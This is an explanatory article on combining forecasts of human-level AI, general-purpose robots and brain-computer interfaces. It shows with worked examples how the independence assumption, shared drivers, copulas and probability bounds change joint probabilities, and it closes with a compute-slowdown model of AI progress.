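# Joint forecasts of AI, robotics and brain-computer interfaces: correlated milestones and the independence assumption

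## What is a joint forecast, and what does it mean to assume independence?

A joint forecast gives the probability that several events will all happen by a stated date. Forecasters make such estimates about technologies that might arrive in the same period, such as artificial intelligence (AI), robots and brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain to a computer. They usually start with a separate forecast for each technology, and the hard part is combining them.

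Suppose a forecaster estimates that by 2040 there is a 60% chance of human-level AI, a 40% chance of capable general-purpose robots, and a 20% chance of widely used brain-computer interfaces (BCIs). To get the chance of all three, she multiplies: 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048, or 4.8%. The quality of this forecast depends on whether the milestones are independent, which she has assumed without saying so. They are independent if learning whether one has arrived would not change her estimates for the other two.

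A milestone is a defined technical or commercial achievement whose date somebody wants to forecast. The forecaster's 60%, 40% and 20% are marginal probabilities, meaning that each concerns one milestone by itself. The joint probability is the probability that all the milestones arrive by the date. A conditional probability is the probability of one milestone given that another has arrived. The milestone that is given need not cause the other or come before it. For example, the probability of human-level AI by 2040 given widely used BCIs by 2040 is the probability the forecaster would assign to AI if she learned for certain that BCIs would be widely used by then, and learned nothing else. This makes sense even if the BCIs would arrive after the AI.

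### The chain rule

One formula connects the three kinds of probability, and it holds whether or not the events have anything to do with each other. For events A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The University of Washington's *Independence*, a chapter of course notes on probability, introduces this chain rule with a shuffled deck of cards. The chance that the top three cards are the ace of spades, the ten of clubs and the four of diamonds, in that order, is 1/52 × 1/51 × 1/50. The denominators shrink because each factor is conditional on the cards already drawn. The rule works with the events in any order, so a forecaster can calculate the joint probability of three milestones in six ways, all with the same answer, and can choose the order that makes the conditional probabilities easiest to judge.

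Two events A and B are independent when P(B given A) equals P(B). If that holds, and P(C given A and B) also equals P(C), the chain rule reduces to P(A) × P(B) × P(C), the product our forecaster computed. Suppose she now decides that robots would have a 55% chance if human-level AI arrived, and BCIs a 30% chance if both of the others did. The chain rule then gives 0.6 × 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.099, about double her first answer, and she doesn't have to change any of her three marginal probabilities.

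In the course notes, three events are independent only if the product rule holds for each pair and for all three together. Checking the pairs alone is not enough. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, any two of the events "the first lands heads", "the second lands heads" and "the two match" are independent. But all three happen together with probability 1/4, while the product of their individual probabilities is 1/8.

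### How a shared driver links two milestones

Two technologies can be dependent even if neither affects the other. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2025) use the fuller name "statistical independence" to stress that the property concerns probabilities, not physical interactions.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave a simple example of this, which Hofer-Szabó quotes in *The Common Cause Principle*. Both lamps in a room go out at the same moment. Neither lamp put out the other, and the likely explanation is a burned-out fuse or some other break in their shared power supply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives probabilities for another of his examples. The leading man and leading lady of a travelling theatre company usually eat at the same restaurant, where the food is tainted with probability 0.1. Each actor falls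 ill with probability 0.8 if the food is tainted and 0.1 if it is not. Each actor's marginal probability of illness is therefore 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17.

If the two illnesses were independent, the chance of both being ill would be 0.17 × 0.17 = 0.0289. But both fall ill with probability 0.64 when the food is bad and 0.01 when it is good. Weighting these by how often each kind of night occurs gives the correct probability, 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.073, about two and a half times the figure under independence. Learning that the leading lady is ill raises the chance that the leading man is ill from 17% to about 43%, not because she has infected him but because her illness is evidence that the food is bad.

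Now suppose a test shows that the food is tainted. The leading man's chance of illness is then 80%, and learning whether the leading lady is ill does not change it. The two illnesses are dependent, but conditionally independent given the state of the food. In Reichenbach's phrase, the common cause "screens off" one effect from the other.

A cause of this kind is a shared driver. Growth in computing power is the obvious candidate for AI and robots, though whether it drives all three technologies is an empirical question. If cheap computing helps both AI and robots, then the arrival of human-level AI is partly evidence that computing power has grown, and a forecaster who learns of it should raise her estimate for robots. If she already knows how much computing power has grown, she might learn nothing more about robots from the arrival of AI. But she might still learn a good deal, since AI could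 help engineers build the robots. Reichenbach's principle allows for direct causes like this as well as shared ones.

Assuming that computing power grows quickly and then multiplying the milestones' probabilities within that scenario can still give the wrong joint probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons. First, events may have more than one common cause, and fixing one leaves any correlation the others produce. For example, a forecaster who fixes computing power has not fixed investors' enthusiasm for technology. Second, when a driver has many possible values and a forecaster groups them into two bins, fixing the bin generally doesn't make the driver's effects independent. "Fast growth" covers some paths that are much faster than others, so within that scenario an AI milestone is still evidence about how fast computing power is growing.

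The driver can also be something that has already happened. In another example from the University of Washington notes, somebody picks at random between two coins, one that lands heads 30% of the time and one that lands heads 90% of the time, and flips the chosen coin three times. The flips do not influence each other, but a person who does not know which coin was chosen should put the chance of three heads at 0.378, while the product of the marginal probabilities, 0.6 each, is 0.216. The chance is higher than the product because each head makes it more likely that the chosen coin is the 90% one. Similarly, if a forecaster is unsure whether technology in general will advance quickly or slowly over the next few decades, the three milestones are dependent in her forecast, even if no machine from one field is ever useful in another.

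### What the three technologies are, and what counts as reaching them

AI is software that performs tasks for which people use their intelligence, such as writing, programming or recognising objects. "Human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) are loose names for systems that match people across most such tasks, so forecasters must define the exact test themselves. A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically. Most robots are built for one job, but a general-purpose robot would do many kinds of manual work, and might be a humanoid or an arm on a moving base. A brain-computer interface (BCI) connects the brain to a computer by recording or stimulating brain activity. Developers aim mainly at medical uses such as restoring function to paralysed people, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the FDA grant market approval for a brain-computer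 interface* (2025). That question counts only devices implanted in or on the brain, not headsets that read signals through the scalp.

To become a milestone, each of these descriptions needs a test, which could be a working demonstration, a regulator's permission or mass adoption. BCIs had passed the first test by 2004 and passed the second in 2026, but have not passed the third. Paralysed people have had implants from a system called BrainGate since 2004, as Columbia Engineering's *Brains and machines* recounts. Neuralink first implanted its device in a living human on 28 January 2024, the date recorded by Jgalt (2022), in *When will Neuralink first implant a brain-machine interface device*, a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus. China's regulator cleared an implant from the company Neuracle for clinical use in March 2026, and Chu (2026), in *2026 marks critical turning point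 for BCI technology*, calls it the first invasive BCI system to get such clearance anywhere. Adoption has hardly begun. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, describes implants as only starting to move from short laboratory sessions into long-term and home use, with safety evidence from small groups of patients.

Even the word "approval" can be ambiguous. In October 2026, the BCI company Paradromics (2026) announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a change to the rules of an early feasibility study, so that participants no longer had to live within a four-hour drive of a study site. This approval does not allow anyone to sell the device.

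Two forecasts for BCI sales to healthy people differ so much that a joint forecast would come out very different depending on which one it used. In Metaculus' *When will the US FDA grant Neuralink permission to sell and implant* (2020), 83 forecasters gave a median date of January 2034 for permission to sell to general consumers, and a 25% chance that it would come by June 2029. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd gave only a 6% chance that any company's implant would be approved for able-bodied people by the end of 2030, even though that question has a later deadline and covers more companies. RAND's criteria are strict, since the approval documents must expressly cover people without severe injury or neurological disorder. But the two crowds also differ, so it is hard to say how much of the gap the wording explains.

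Robots have the same problem. The roboticist Benjie Holson devised a set of household challenges for humanoids when he thought home robots were 15 years away, and robots beat his test within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. But Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reports Stanford's AI Index finding that humanoids still fail at about 88% of household tasks. Both results can be true because, as Rivière and Denain of the research institute Epoch AI warn, robots may perform a task well in a demonstration but unreliably in deployment. They find that robots already navigate commercially, for example to deliver food, but cannot yet do most industrial and household tasks commercially. Even if robots became reliable, there would not necessarily be many of them. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How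 Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, distinguish a leap in capability from the factories and component supplies that mass production would need. The roboticist Rodney Brooks considers getting things to work at scale "orders of magnitude harder" than getting them to work for the first few dozen customers.

The choice of test also changes how strongly the milestones depend on each other. A robot demonstration may depend mostly on software, so whatever speeds up AI may also bring the demonstration forward. Mass adoption of robots requires factories, and approval of an implant requires clinical trials in people, which more computing power may do little to shorten. A forecaster could reasonably assume strong dependence among three demonstrations and much weaker dependence among three adoption milestones.

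Sometimes the dependence comes from the definitions alone. Metaculus's criteria for general AI include the ability to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari when given suitable robotic hardware, so reaching the AI milestone requires reaching a robot milestone. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry illustrates this kind of dependence with a dartboard on which one region lies inside another. A dart that hits the inner region also hits the outer one, so the correlation needs no causal explanation. If our forecaster used this AI definition and also accepted the model car as proof of a capable robot, the probability of robots given AI would be 1. Her marginal probabilities of 60% for AI and 40% for robots would then contradict each other, because an event cannot be more probable than another event it requires.

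Other definitions of AGI exclude robotics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Any remaining link between AGI and robotics would then reflect a real connection, not the definition. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of such forecasts by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises the Metaculus definition for including robotics, since robotics lags and an AI able to do remote work might come sooner. The review also shows how much small changes in wording affect forecasts. Researchers in one large survey gave a 50% chance by 2047 to AI that could do every task better or more cheaply than people,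 but only a 20% chance by 2079 to the automation of all occupations, even though occupations are made up of tasks.

A published date may be conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put AGI at 2050, conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that it exists, and gave that condition an 80% probability. By the chain rule, the chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% than to 50%, though this estimate is rough because medians of separate answers need not combine this way. Using 50% in a joint forecast would treat a conditional probability as a marginal one.

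### All of them, any of them, and the time between them

Users of a joint forecast need different probabilities, and dependence affects each probability differently. Someone planning for a world with all three technologies needs the probability that every milestone arrives, while someone who would have to act if even one arrived needs the probability of at least one. Under independence, our forecaster's probability of at least one is 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 81%, compared with 4.8% for all three.

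When a shared driver helps every milestone, a forecaster who assumes independence will underestimate the chance that all of them arrive and overestimate the chance that at least one does, because successes tend to occur together, and so do failures. In the mystery coin example, not knowing which coin is in use raises the chance of three heads to 0.378, from 0.216 for independent flips with the same marginal probability. It also lowers the chance of at least one head from 0.936 to 0.828.

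We can infer little about the time between arrivals from probabilities for a single date. For example, AI and robots might each have an even chance of arriving in 2030 or 2040. If the dates are independent, the technologies arrive ten years apart half the time, but if a single factor determines both dates, they always arrive in the same year. The marginal forecasts are the same in both cases.

For the same reason, subtracting one median date from another is a poor way to forecast a gap. In 2026 the Metaculus medians were September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the more demanding general AI, about 38 months apart. That difference may not equal the median gap, and it doesn't show how widely the gap might vary. Metaculus has asked its forecasters directly about one such gap, the number of months between a weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. The median answer was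 28.1 months, with a range from about 8 months to almost ten years.

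## How much does correlation change a joint probability?

Suppose our forecaster now puts the probability by 2040 at 0.5 for human-level AI, 0.3 for capable robots and 0.1 for widely used BCIs. If the three milestones are independent, their joint probability is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.015. Without assuming independence, the joint probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1 with the same marginal probabilities.

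### The Fréchet bounds

The limits of 0 and 0.1 are called the Fréchet bounds. If there are 100 equally likely futures, with human-level AI in 50 of them, robots in 30 and BCIs in 10, at most 10 can have all three. So the joint probability can't exceed the smallest marginal probability, and it reaches that limit if every future with BCIs also has AI and robots.

The lower bound comes from counting the futures that lack each technology. Of the 100 futures, 50 lack AI, 70 lack robots and 90 lack BCIs. These gaps add up to 210, enough for every future to lack at least one technology, so the joint probability can be zero. If each milestone had a probability of 0.9, the gaps would add up to only 30, and at least 70 futures would have all three. In general, the joint probability of n milestones is at least the sum of their marginal probabilities minus (n − 1), or zero if that number is negative.

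Dependence matters less when every milestone is likely. With three milestones at 0.9, the product is 0.729 and the joint probability must lie between 0.7 and 0.9, so assuming independence cannot cause a large error. In our forecaster's case, by contrast, the upper bound is 6.7 times the product.

### Adding a shared driver

Now suppose that computing power will grow either fast or slowly, with equal probability, and that the growth rate affects all three milestones. Within each scenario the milestones are independent, so she can multiply their probabilities.

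| | Fast growth | Slow growth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Robots | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| BCIs | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| All three | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.0305 |
| At least one | 0.915 | 0.316 | 0.6155 |

The marginal probabilities are the same as before, but the joint probability is now 0.0305. Dividing it by the product of the marginals, 0.015, gives a dependence ratio of about 2. Nearly all of the joint probability comes from the fast scenario.

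This doubling comes from modest changes to two of the probabilities. Learning that AI has arrived raises the chance of fast growth from 0.5 to 0.8, which raises the chance of robots from 0.3 to 0.42. If robots have arrived too, the chance of BCIs rises from 0.1 to about 0.145. By the chain rule, the joint probability is then 0.5 × 0.42 × 0.145, about twice the original product.

As with the mystery coin, the chance of at least one milestone falls, here from 0.685 to about 0.616. The expected number of milestones stays at 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9 with or without the shared driver. This is a simple case of a result that Loginov (2026) proves in *Worst-case bias of the independence assumption for functions of two ordinal variables*: assuming independence causes no error in the average of a quantity that just adds up a separate contribution from each input. A planner could therefore ignore dependence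 when estimating the average cost if costs simply add up across the three technologies, but not when estimating something that depends on the combination of milestones.

### Small event correlations can have large effects

Event correlation, or phi, measures how strongly two yes-or-no outcomes go together. For milestones A and B with probabilities a and b:

event correlation = (P(A and B) − ab) / √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

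As Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, point out, two marginal probabilities and this one number completely determine the joint distribution of a pair of events. Turning the formula around gives the joint probability:

P(A and B) = ab + event correlation × √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

In the example with fast and slow growth, the event correlations are surprisingly low.

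| Pair | Product | Joint probability | Dependence ratio | Event correlation | Highest possible event correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and robots | 0.15 | 0.21 | 1.40 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| AI and BCIs | 0.05 | 0.065 | 1.30 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Robots and BCIs | 0.03 | 0.04 | 1.33 | 0.07 | 0.51 |

Ignoring correlations of 0.26, 0.10 and 0.07 would give a forecaster half the correct joint probability, even though correlations that small might seem safe to ignore.

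The effect is even larger for rarer events. *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts* (Mori, 2026) fits several models to Moody's records of corporate defaults from 1920 to 2023. In the model that fitted best in a first comparison, a firm has about a 1.2% chance of defaulting in a given year, and the event correlation between two firms is only about 0.015. Even so, any two firms are about 2.3 times as likely to default in the same year as they would be if defaults were independent.

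### What does "a correlation of 0.7" mean?

Suppose two technologies each have a probability of 0.5, and their correlation is given as 0.7. If this is an event correlation, the joint probability is 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.425.

But it might be a latent correlation, which links hidden continuous variables that lie behind the two outcomes. For example, the hidden variable for each technology could represent how early it arrives, and the milestone counts as reached if the arrival comes before the deadline. To link the variables, modellers use a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into one joint distribution. The most common choice is the Gaussian copula, which links them in the way that correlated normal (bell-curve) variables are linked. For two events at 0.5 with a latent correlation of 0.7, it gives

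0.25 + arcsin(0.7)/(2π) ≈ 0.373

and an event correlation of about 0.49. Loginov gives the general rule for events at 0.5: the event correlation is (2/π) × arcsin of the latent correlation, so a latent correlation of 0.3 becomes an event correlation of 0.19. If the speaker really meant that one technology has a 70% chance given the other, the joint probability is different again, at 0.35. And a correlation between the durations of successive steps is yet another quantity.

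For milestones with unequal probabilities, an event correlation of 0.7 may be impossible. If AI has a probability of 0.5 and BCIs 0.1, that correlation would require a joint probability of 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.155, which exceeds the probability of BCIs alone. The joint probability can be at most 0.1 (the Fréchet upper bound), so the event correlation can be at most (0.1 − 0.05)/0.15, or about 0.33. An event correlation of 1 is possible only if the two marginal probabilities are equal, as *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026) notes. Ignoring these limits can produce negative probabilities. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues give the example of two events at 0.3 and 0.2 with a supposed correlation of −1, for which the formula returns a joint probability of −0.123.

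A latent correlation of 0.7 between AI and BCIs is possible, and gives an event correlation of about 0.30. In *A Practical Guide to Simulating Correlated Binary Outcomes*, Wong and Ben Chaouch (2026) warn against a common shortcut in simulations of events such as drug-development milestones. Modellers enter the desired event correlation as the latent correlation, which usually gives the simulated events the wrong correlation. The modeller should instead solve for the latent correlation that produces the desired event correlation at the given marginal probabilities. For our forecaster's AI and robots, an event correlation of 0.26 requires a latent correlation of about 0.42.

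### The one-factor Gaussian copula, step by step

The simplest way to apply a Gaussian copula to three milestones is to assume that one hidden factor affects all three. Lenders use this model, which Mori calls the Vasicek model, to estimate how many borrowers will default together. It assumes a latent correlation r between every pair of milestones and works as follows.

1. Turn each marginal probability into a threshold on the standard normal curve, so that the area below the threshold equals the probability. The thresholds are 0 for AI, −0.52 for robots and −1.28 for BCIs.
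2. Give each milestone a hidden score equal to √r × F + √(1 − r) × e. The shared factor F is the same for all three, while each milestone has its own independent noise e. Both are standard normal variables.
3. Count a milestone as reached if its score is at or below its threshold. A low score means an early arrival, so a low F is good news for all three technologies. Each milestone keeps its original marginal probability.
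4. Fix a value of F. Each milestone now has the conditional probability Φ((threshold − √r × F)/√(1 − r)), where Φ is the area under the normal curve below a given point. Only the independent noise is left, so multiply the three conditional probabilities.
5. Average these products over all values of F, weighted by the normal curve.

Take r = 0.5. When F is at its average value of 0, the conditional probabilities are 0.50, 0.23 and 0.035, and their product is only 0.004. When F is −1, they are 0.84, 0.60 and 0.21, and the product is 0.105. The average over all values of F is 0.058. Repeating the calculation for other values of r gives these results:

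| Latent correlation | Joint probability of all three | Dependence ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.030 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.039 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.058 | 3.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.079 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 6.7 |

A latent correlation of only 0.2 has about the same effect on the joint probability as the fast and slow growth scenarios. The effects are similar because the two models have the same structure. In both, the milestones are independent once the shared driver is known, but the driver has two possible values in the scenario model and a continuous range in the latent-correlation model. *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk* (Frey and McNeil, 2003) shows that essentially all the hidden-variable models lenders use in practice can be rewritten with this structure. So our forecaster can describe the dependence in whichever form she finds easier to judge. She may well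 find it easier to say how likely robots would be if computing power grew quickly than to choose a latent correlation.

A single r in the one-factor model implies that AI is as closely tied to BCIs as to robots, which is a strong assumption. A forecaster can relax it by giving each milestone its own sensitivity to F or by choosing a separate latent correlation for each pair.

### Why three pairs do not determine the triple

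Even the correct event correlation for every pair does not determine the probability that all three milestones arrive. Suppose our forecaster knows only the marginal probabilities and the three pair probabilities in the table above. Let t be the probability of all three. The probability of robots and BCIs without AI is then 0.04 − t, which can't be negative, so t is at most 0.04. The probability of BCIs alone is 0.1 − 0.065 − 0.04 + t, or t − 0.005, so t is at least 0.005. Every value from 0.005 to 0.04 is consistent with what she knows. The shared-driver model gives 0.0305 only because it also assumes that the milestones are independent once growth is known.

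The bottom of this range is below 0.015, so the plain product can overestimate the probability of all three milestones even when every pair is positively correlated. But if a single driver raises or lowers all three probabilities together and the milestones are otherwise independent, the joint probability is always at least the product.

Knowing that each pair is uncorrelated does not determine the joint probability either, as the two coin tosses showed. In our forecaster's case, the probability of all three could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.03. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) describes the general method for finding such ranges. The method treats the probability of each combination of outcomes as an unknown, then uses linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to find the highest and lowest joint probabilities that the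 known probabilities allow. The number of unknowns doubles with each added milestone, but three milestones have only eight.

Wong and Ben Chaouch use the same technique to check whether a set of correlations is possible. Each pairwise correlation can be possible by itself even when no joint distribution fits all of them. For example, two fair coins could always land on opposite sides, but three could not, because two must match. Even if the event correlations are possible, the latent correlations that a modeller calculates for each pair may not be consistent with a single Gaussian model.

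### The choice of copula matters most for rare events

Two copulas can give the same joint probability for likely events and very different ones for unlikely events. Frey and McNeil discuss an alternative to the Gaussian copula called the Clayton copula. In its simplest version, the joint probability of two events with probabilities a and b is 1/(1/a + 1/b − 1). If both events have a probability of 0.5, this is exactly 1/3, the same as for a Gaussian copula with a latent correlation of 0.5.

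If each event has a 1% chance, the joint probability is 0.0001 under independence, about 0.0013 with the Gaussian copula and about 0.0050 with the Clayton copula. For our forecaster's three milestones, which are less rare, the Gaussian copula gives 0.058 and the Clayton gives 0.075, a proportionally smaller but still noticeable gap.

The difference lies in tail dependence, the limit of the probability of one event given the other as both events become rarer. Under a Gaussian copula this limit is zero unless the latent correlation is 1, so joint extremes are rare, as the textbook *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains. The limit is positive under the Clayton copula and under the Student t copula, which multiplies all the hidden scores by a shared random factor. Frey and McNeil report that a t copula tends to produce many more joint defaults than a Gaussian copula with the same latent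 correlations, even when the two copulas are quite similar.

Researchers in finance have debated how much this matters. According to *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences*, confusing the two copulas is fairly harmless in some cases, but at correlations above about 0.7 to 0.8 the Gaussian can understate the chance of simultaneous extremes by a substantial amount. Furman, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016) argue in *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited* that the usual measures may understate tail dependence in other copulas, though not in the Gaussian, and see this as a further reason to replace the Gaussian.

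For technology forecasts, the practical worry is about joint forecasts for early dates, when every milestone is unlikely. A latent correlation that seems reasonable for 2050 could badly understate the chance that all the milestones are reached by 2030, if futures with very early AI also have unusually fast progress in much else. Forecasters can hardly hope to find the right copula from data, because there is so little data on technologies that don't exist yet. Even with 104 years of default counts, Mori found that quite different mechanisms could produce similar patterns. The sensible course is to try more than one copula and see whether the answer changes.

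### When the plain product is too high

Multiplying the individual probabilities overstates the joint probability when reaching one milestone makes the others less likely. Suppose robots and BCIs compete for the same investors, and the money is equally likely to go mainly to either. If it goes mainly to robots, robots have a probability of 0.5 and BCIs 0.05. If it goes mainly to BCIs, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.15. The marginal probabilities are still 0.3 for robots and 0.1 for BCIs, but the chance of both falls from 0.03 to 0.02. If AI is independent of this competition, the chance of all three falls from 0.015 to 0.01. The chance of at least one milestone rises slightly, from 0.685 to 0.69, because robots and BCIs are now each more likely to succeed when the other fails.

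Real technologies could easily have both kinds of link at once, with cheap computing helping robots and BCIs while they compete for engineers and money. The overall correlation could then be positive or negative, and it could depend on the deadline if competition matters most in the early years and shared progress later. Loginov uses "negative quadrant dependence" for the case in which the product of the separate probabilities is never lower than the joint probability, whatever thresholds are chosen for the two variables, so competition in one period is not enough to establish it.

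### What if the dependence is unknown?

A forecaster can use probability bounds analysis to calculate the full range of joint probabilities that her information allows, without choosing a correlation. Suppose our forecaster is also unsure of her marginal probabilities and gives ranges of 0.4 to 0.6 for AI, 0.2 to 0.4 for robots and 0.05 to 0.15 for BCIs. If the milestones are independent, the joint probability is between 0.004 and 0.036. If she knows nothing about their dependence, it is between 0 and 0.15.

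In *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, Iskandar (2026) extends the method to models with several uncertain inputs. When an analyst cannot justify a single distribution for an input, she describes it with a probability box, a pair of curves that enclose every distribution consistent with what she knows. Iskandar's procedure divides each input's distribution into slices and combines the slices into cells. It finds the model's lowest and highest output in each cell and assigns each cell a probability. If the inputs are independent, the analyst multiplies the slice probabilities, and if she trusts a particular copula, she uses that instead. If she knows nothing about the dependence, she uses linear programming to find the assignments that give the most extreme results without changing the marginal information.

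Iskandar tries this on a decision about how many imported animals to test for disease. The uncertain inputs are the infection probability, the cost of an outbreak, and two measures of the test's accuracy. Iskandar compares eleven scenarios with different assumptions about dependence. If all the inputs are independent, the chance of a loss above 3 million is between 0 and 0.477. The widest range, 0 to 0.525, occurs when the link between the disease inputs and the test inputs is unknown. The upper limit for the median loss rises from 2.91 million to 3.08 million.

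Iskandar concludes that dependence materially affects the results, but in this example it matters much less than uncertainty about the inputs, which makes the range very wide even under independence. Some of the smaller differences may also be numerical error. For example, allowing any dependence between the two accuracy measures, instead of one particular copula, should never narrow a range, but in one comparison it lowers the upper limit for the median from 3.02 million to 2.97 million.

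Dependence matters far more in Miralles-Dolz and colleagues' calculation of the chance that a pressure tank fails. If the tank's components fail independently, the probability is between about 0.00003 and 0.00004. If the dependence between them is unknown, the probability could be as high as 0.00019, almost five times the upper limit under independence. An engineer who had to keep the risk below 0.0001 could approve the tank if the components were known to fail independently, but not if their dependence was unknown.

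Iskandar acknowledges that the method does not help an analyst choose a copula, that its bounds are only as reliable as the evidence behind the inputs, and that it can need a lot of computation. For example, 20 inputs with five slices each produce about 95 trillion cells. Computation is not a problem for three yes-or-no milestones, but a range of 0 to 0.1 may be too wide to guide a decision.

Partial knowledge about correlation can narrow the range of possible joint probabilities. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues let an analyst enter a range for the event correlation instead of a single value. If our forecaster believes that the event correlation between AI and BCIs is between 0 and 0.2, the chance of both is between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0 to 0.1 if she knows nothing about the correlation. For all three milestones, if she is confident that the only link is a shared driver that makes each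 of them more likely, she can raise the lower limit from 0 to 0.015, the product of the three individual probabilities.

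## What could make AI, robotics and brain-computer interfaces advance together?

Our forecaster can use 0.015 as her lower limit only if a shared driver that helps all three technologies is the only link between them. To judge whether that assumption is reasonable, she needs to know what the fields have in common and how they affect each other.

### Shared drivers, chains and competition

The obvious shared driver is computing power. AI companies need it to train models, and robotics companies need it to train the software that controls their robots. Its supply depends on chip factories and investors' money. BCI companies probably need much less computing power, but they also depend on investors, so a collapse in technology shares could slow all three fields at once.

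AI could also speed up the other two fields directly, for example by helping engineers write control software or design electrodes. Suppose human-level AI by 2040 has a probability of 0.5, as before. The robotics milestone has a probability of 0.4 if human-level AI arrives by then and 0.2 if it doesn't, and the BCI milestone has a probability of 0.13 if it arrives and 0.07 if it doesn't. The marginal probabilities are still 0.3 for robotics and 0.1 for BCIs. If AI is the only link between the two fields, the chance of all three milestones is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.13 = 0.026, compared with 0.015 under independence. The chance of both the robotics and BCI milestones also rises slightly, from 0.03 to 0.033, even though neither field helps the other.

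A causal chain from one field to another takes time to work. Human-level AI that arrived in 2039 could do little to help an implant finish its clinical trials by 2040, but AI that arrived in 2030 might help a lot. The dependence from a chain should therefore be weak for early deadlines and stronger for later ones. A shared driver doesn't need this extra time, because it affects all the fields from the start.

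Competition for chips, money and engineers makes the fields less likely to advance together, as in the earlier example where robots and BCIs competed for the same investors. But if investors put more money into technology as a whole, all three fields can gain.

### A model of compute and AI progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. They measure progress by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI has a given chance of completing. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. METR's tasks mainly involve software engineering,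 machine learning and cybersecurity.

The model has two equations. The first is

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the quality of the algorithms, expressed as a multiplier on compute. If better algorithms give the same result with half the operations, A has doubled. The product A × C is "effective compute", and F is whatever function turns it into a time horizon.

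The second equation describes how algorithms improve, and comes from economists' models of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas, and λ and β are positive constants. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. As algorithms improve, A^β rises, so each further percentage gain takes more experiments. Algorithms can improve at a steady rate only if experimental compute keeps growing, and their growth rate settles at λ/β times that of E.

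Both parts of effective compute therefore depend on how fast compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experimental compute each keep a constant share of a company's total research compute. They then add an observation: from 2019 to 2025, time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates. In the model, this can happen only if a given percentage increase in effective compute always produces the same percentage increase in time horizon, which makes F a power law. The result is

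growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of research compute

They estimate that time horizon rises with effective compute to the power of about 0.454, so ten times the effective compute gives about 2.8 times the time horizon. They also estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold. If training compute also quadruples each year, effective compute grows 14-fold and time horizon about 3.3-fold, doubling every seven months. If both growth rates halve, so that training compute only doubles each year, time horizon takes 14 months to double.

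Whitfill and colleagues tested one prediction of the model. Among AI models built with the same algorithms, a graph of time horizon against training compute should be a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for every family of models. They used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families whose members differ in size but have nearly the same training methods. They mostly estimated time horizons from benchmark scores, but for Llama they ran METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does.

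A single slope fitted all 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.906 (1 is a perfect fit) after allowing for a different starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. But the trend levelled off for the largest models, possibly because Llama's developers used the same amount of training data for every size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the minimum that could have trained an equally accurate model, which raised the R² to 0.949.

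### Why one slowdown delays many milestones

Whitfill and colleagues projected time horizons from OpenAI's own forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, and assumed that growth would then continue at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the old trend implies. A one-week time horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by only about two years.

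The delays differ because easier milestones arrive before the slowdown has had much effect. Suppose growth in time horizons halves at the start of 2028. Progress that would have taken one year now takes two, so a milestone due at the start of 2029 slips by one year, and one due at the start of 2032 slips by four. The gap between them grows from three years to six. A forecaster who moved every date back by the same amount would get both the later dates and the gaps wrong.

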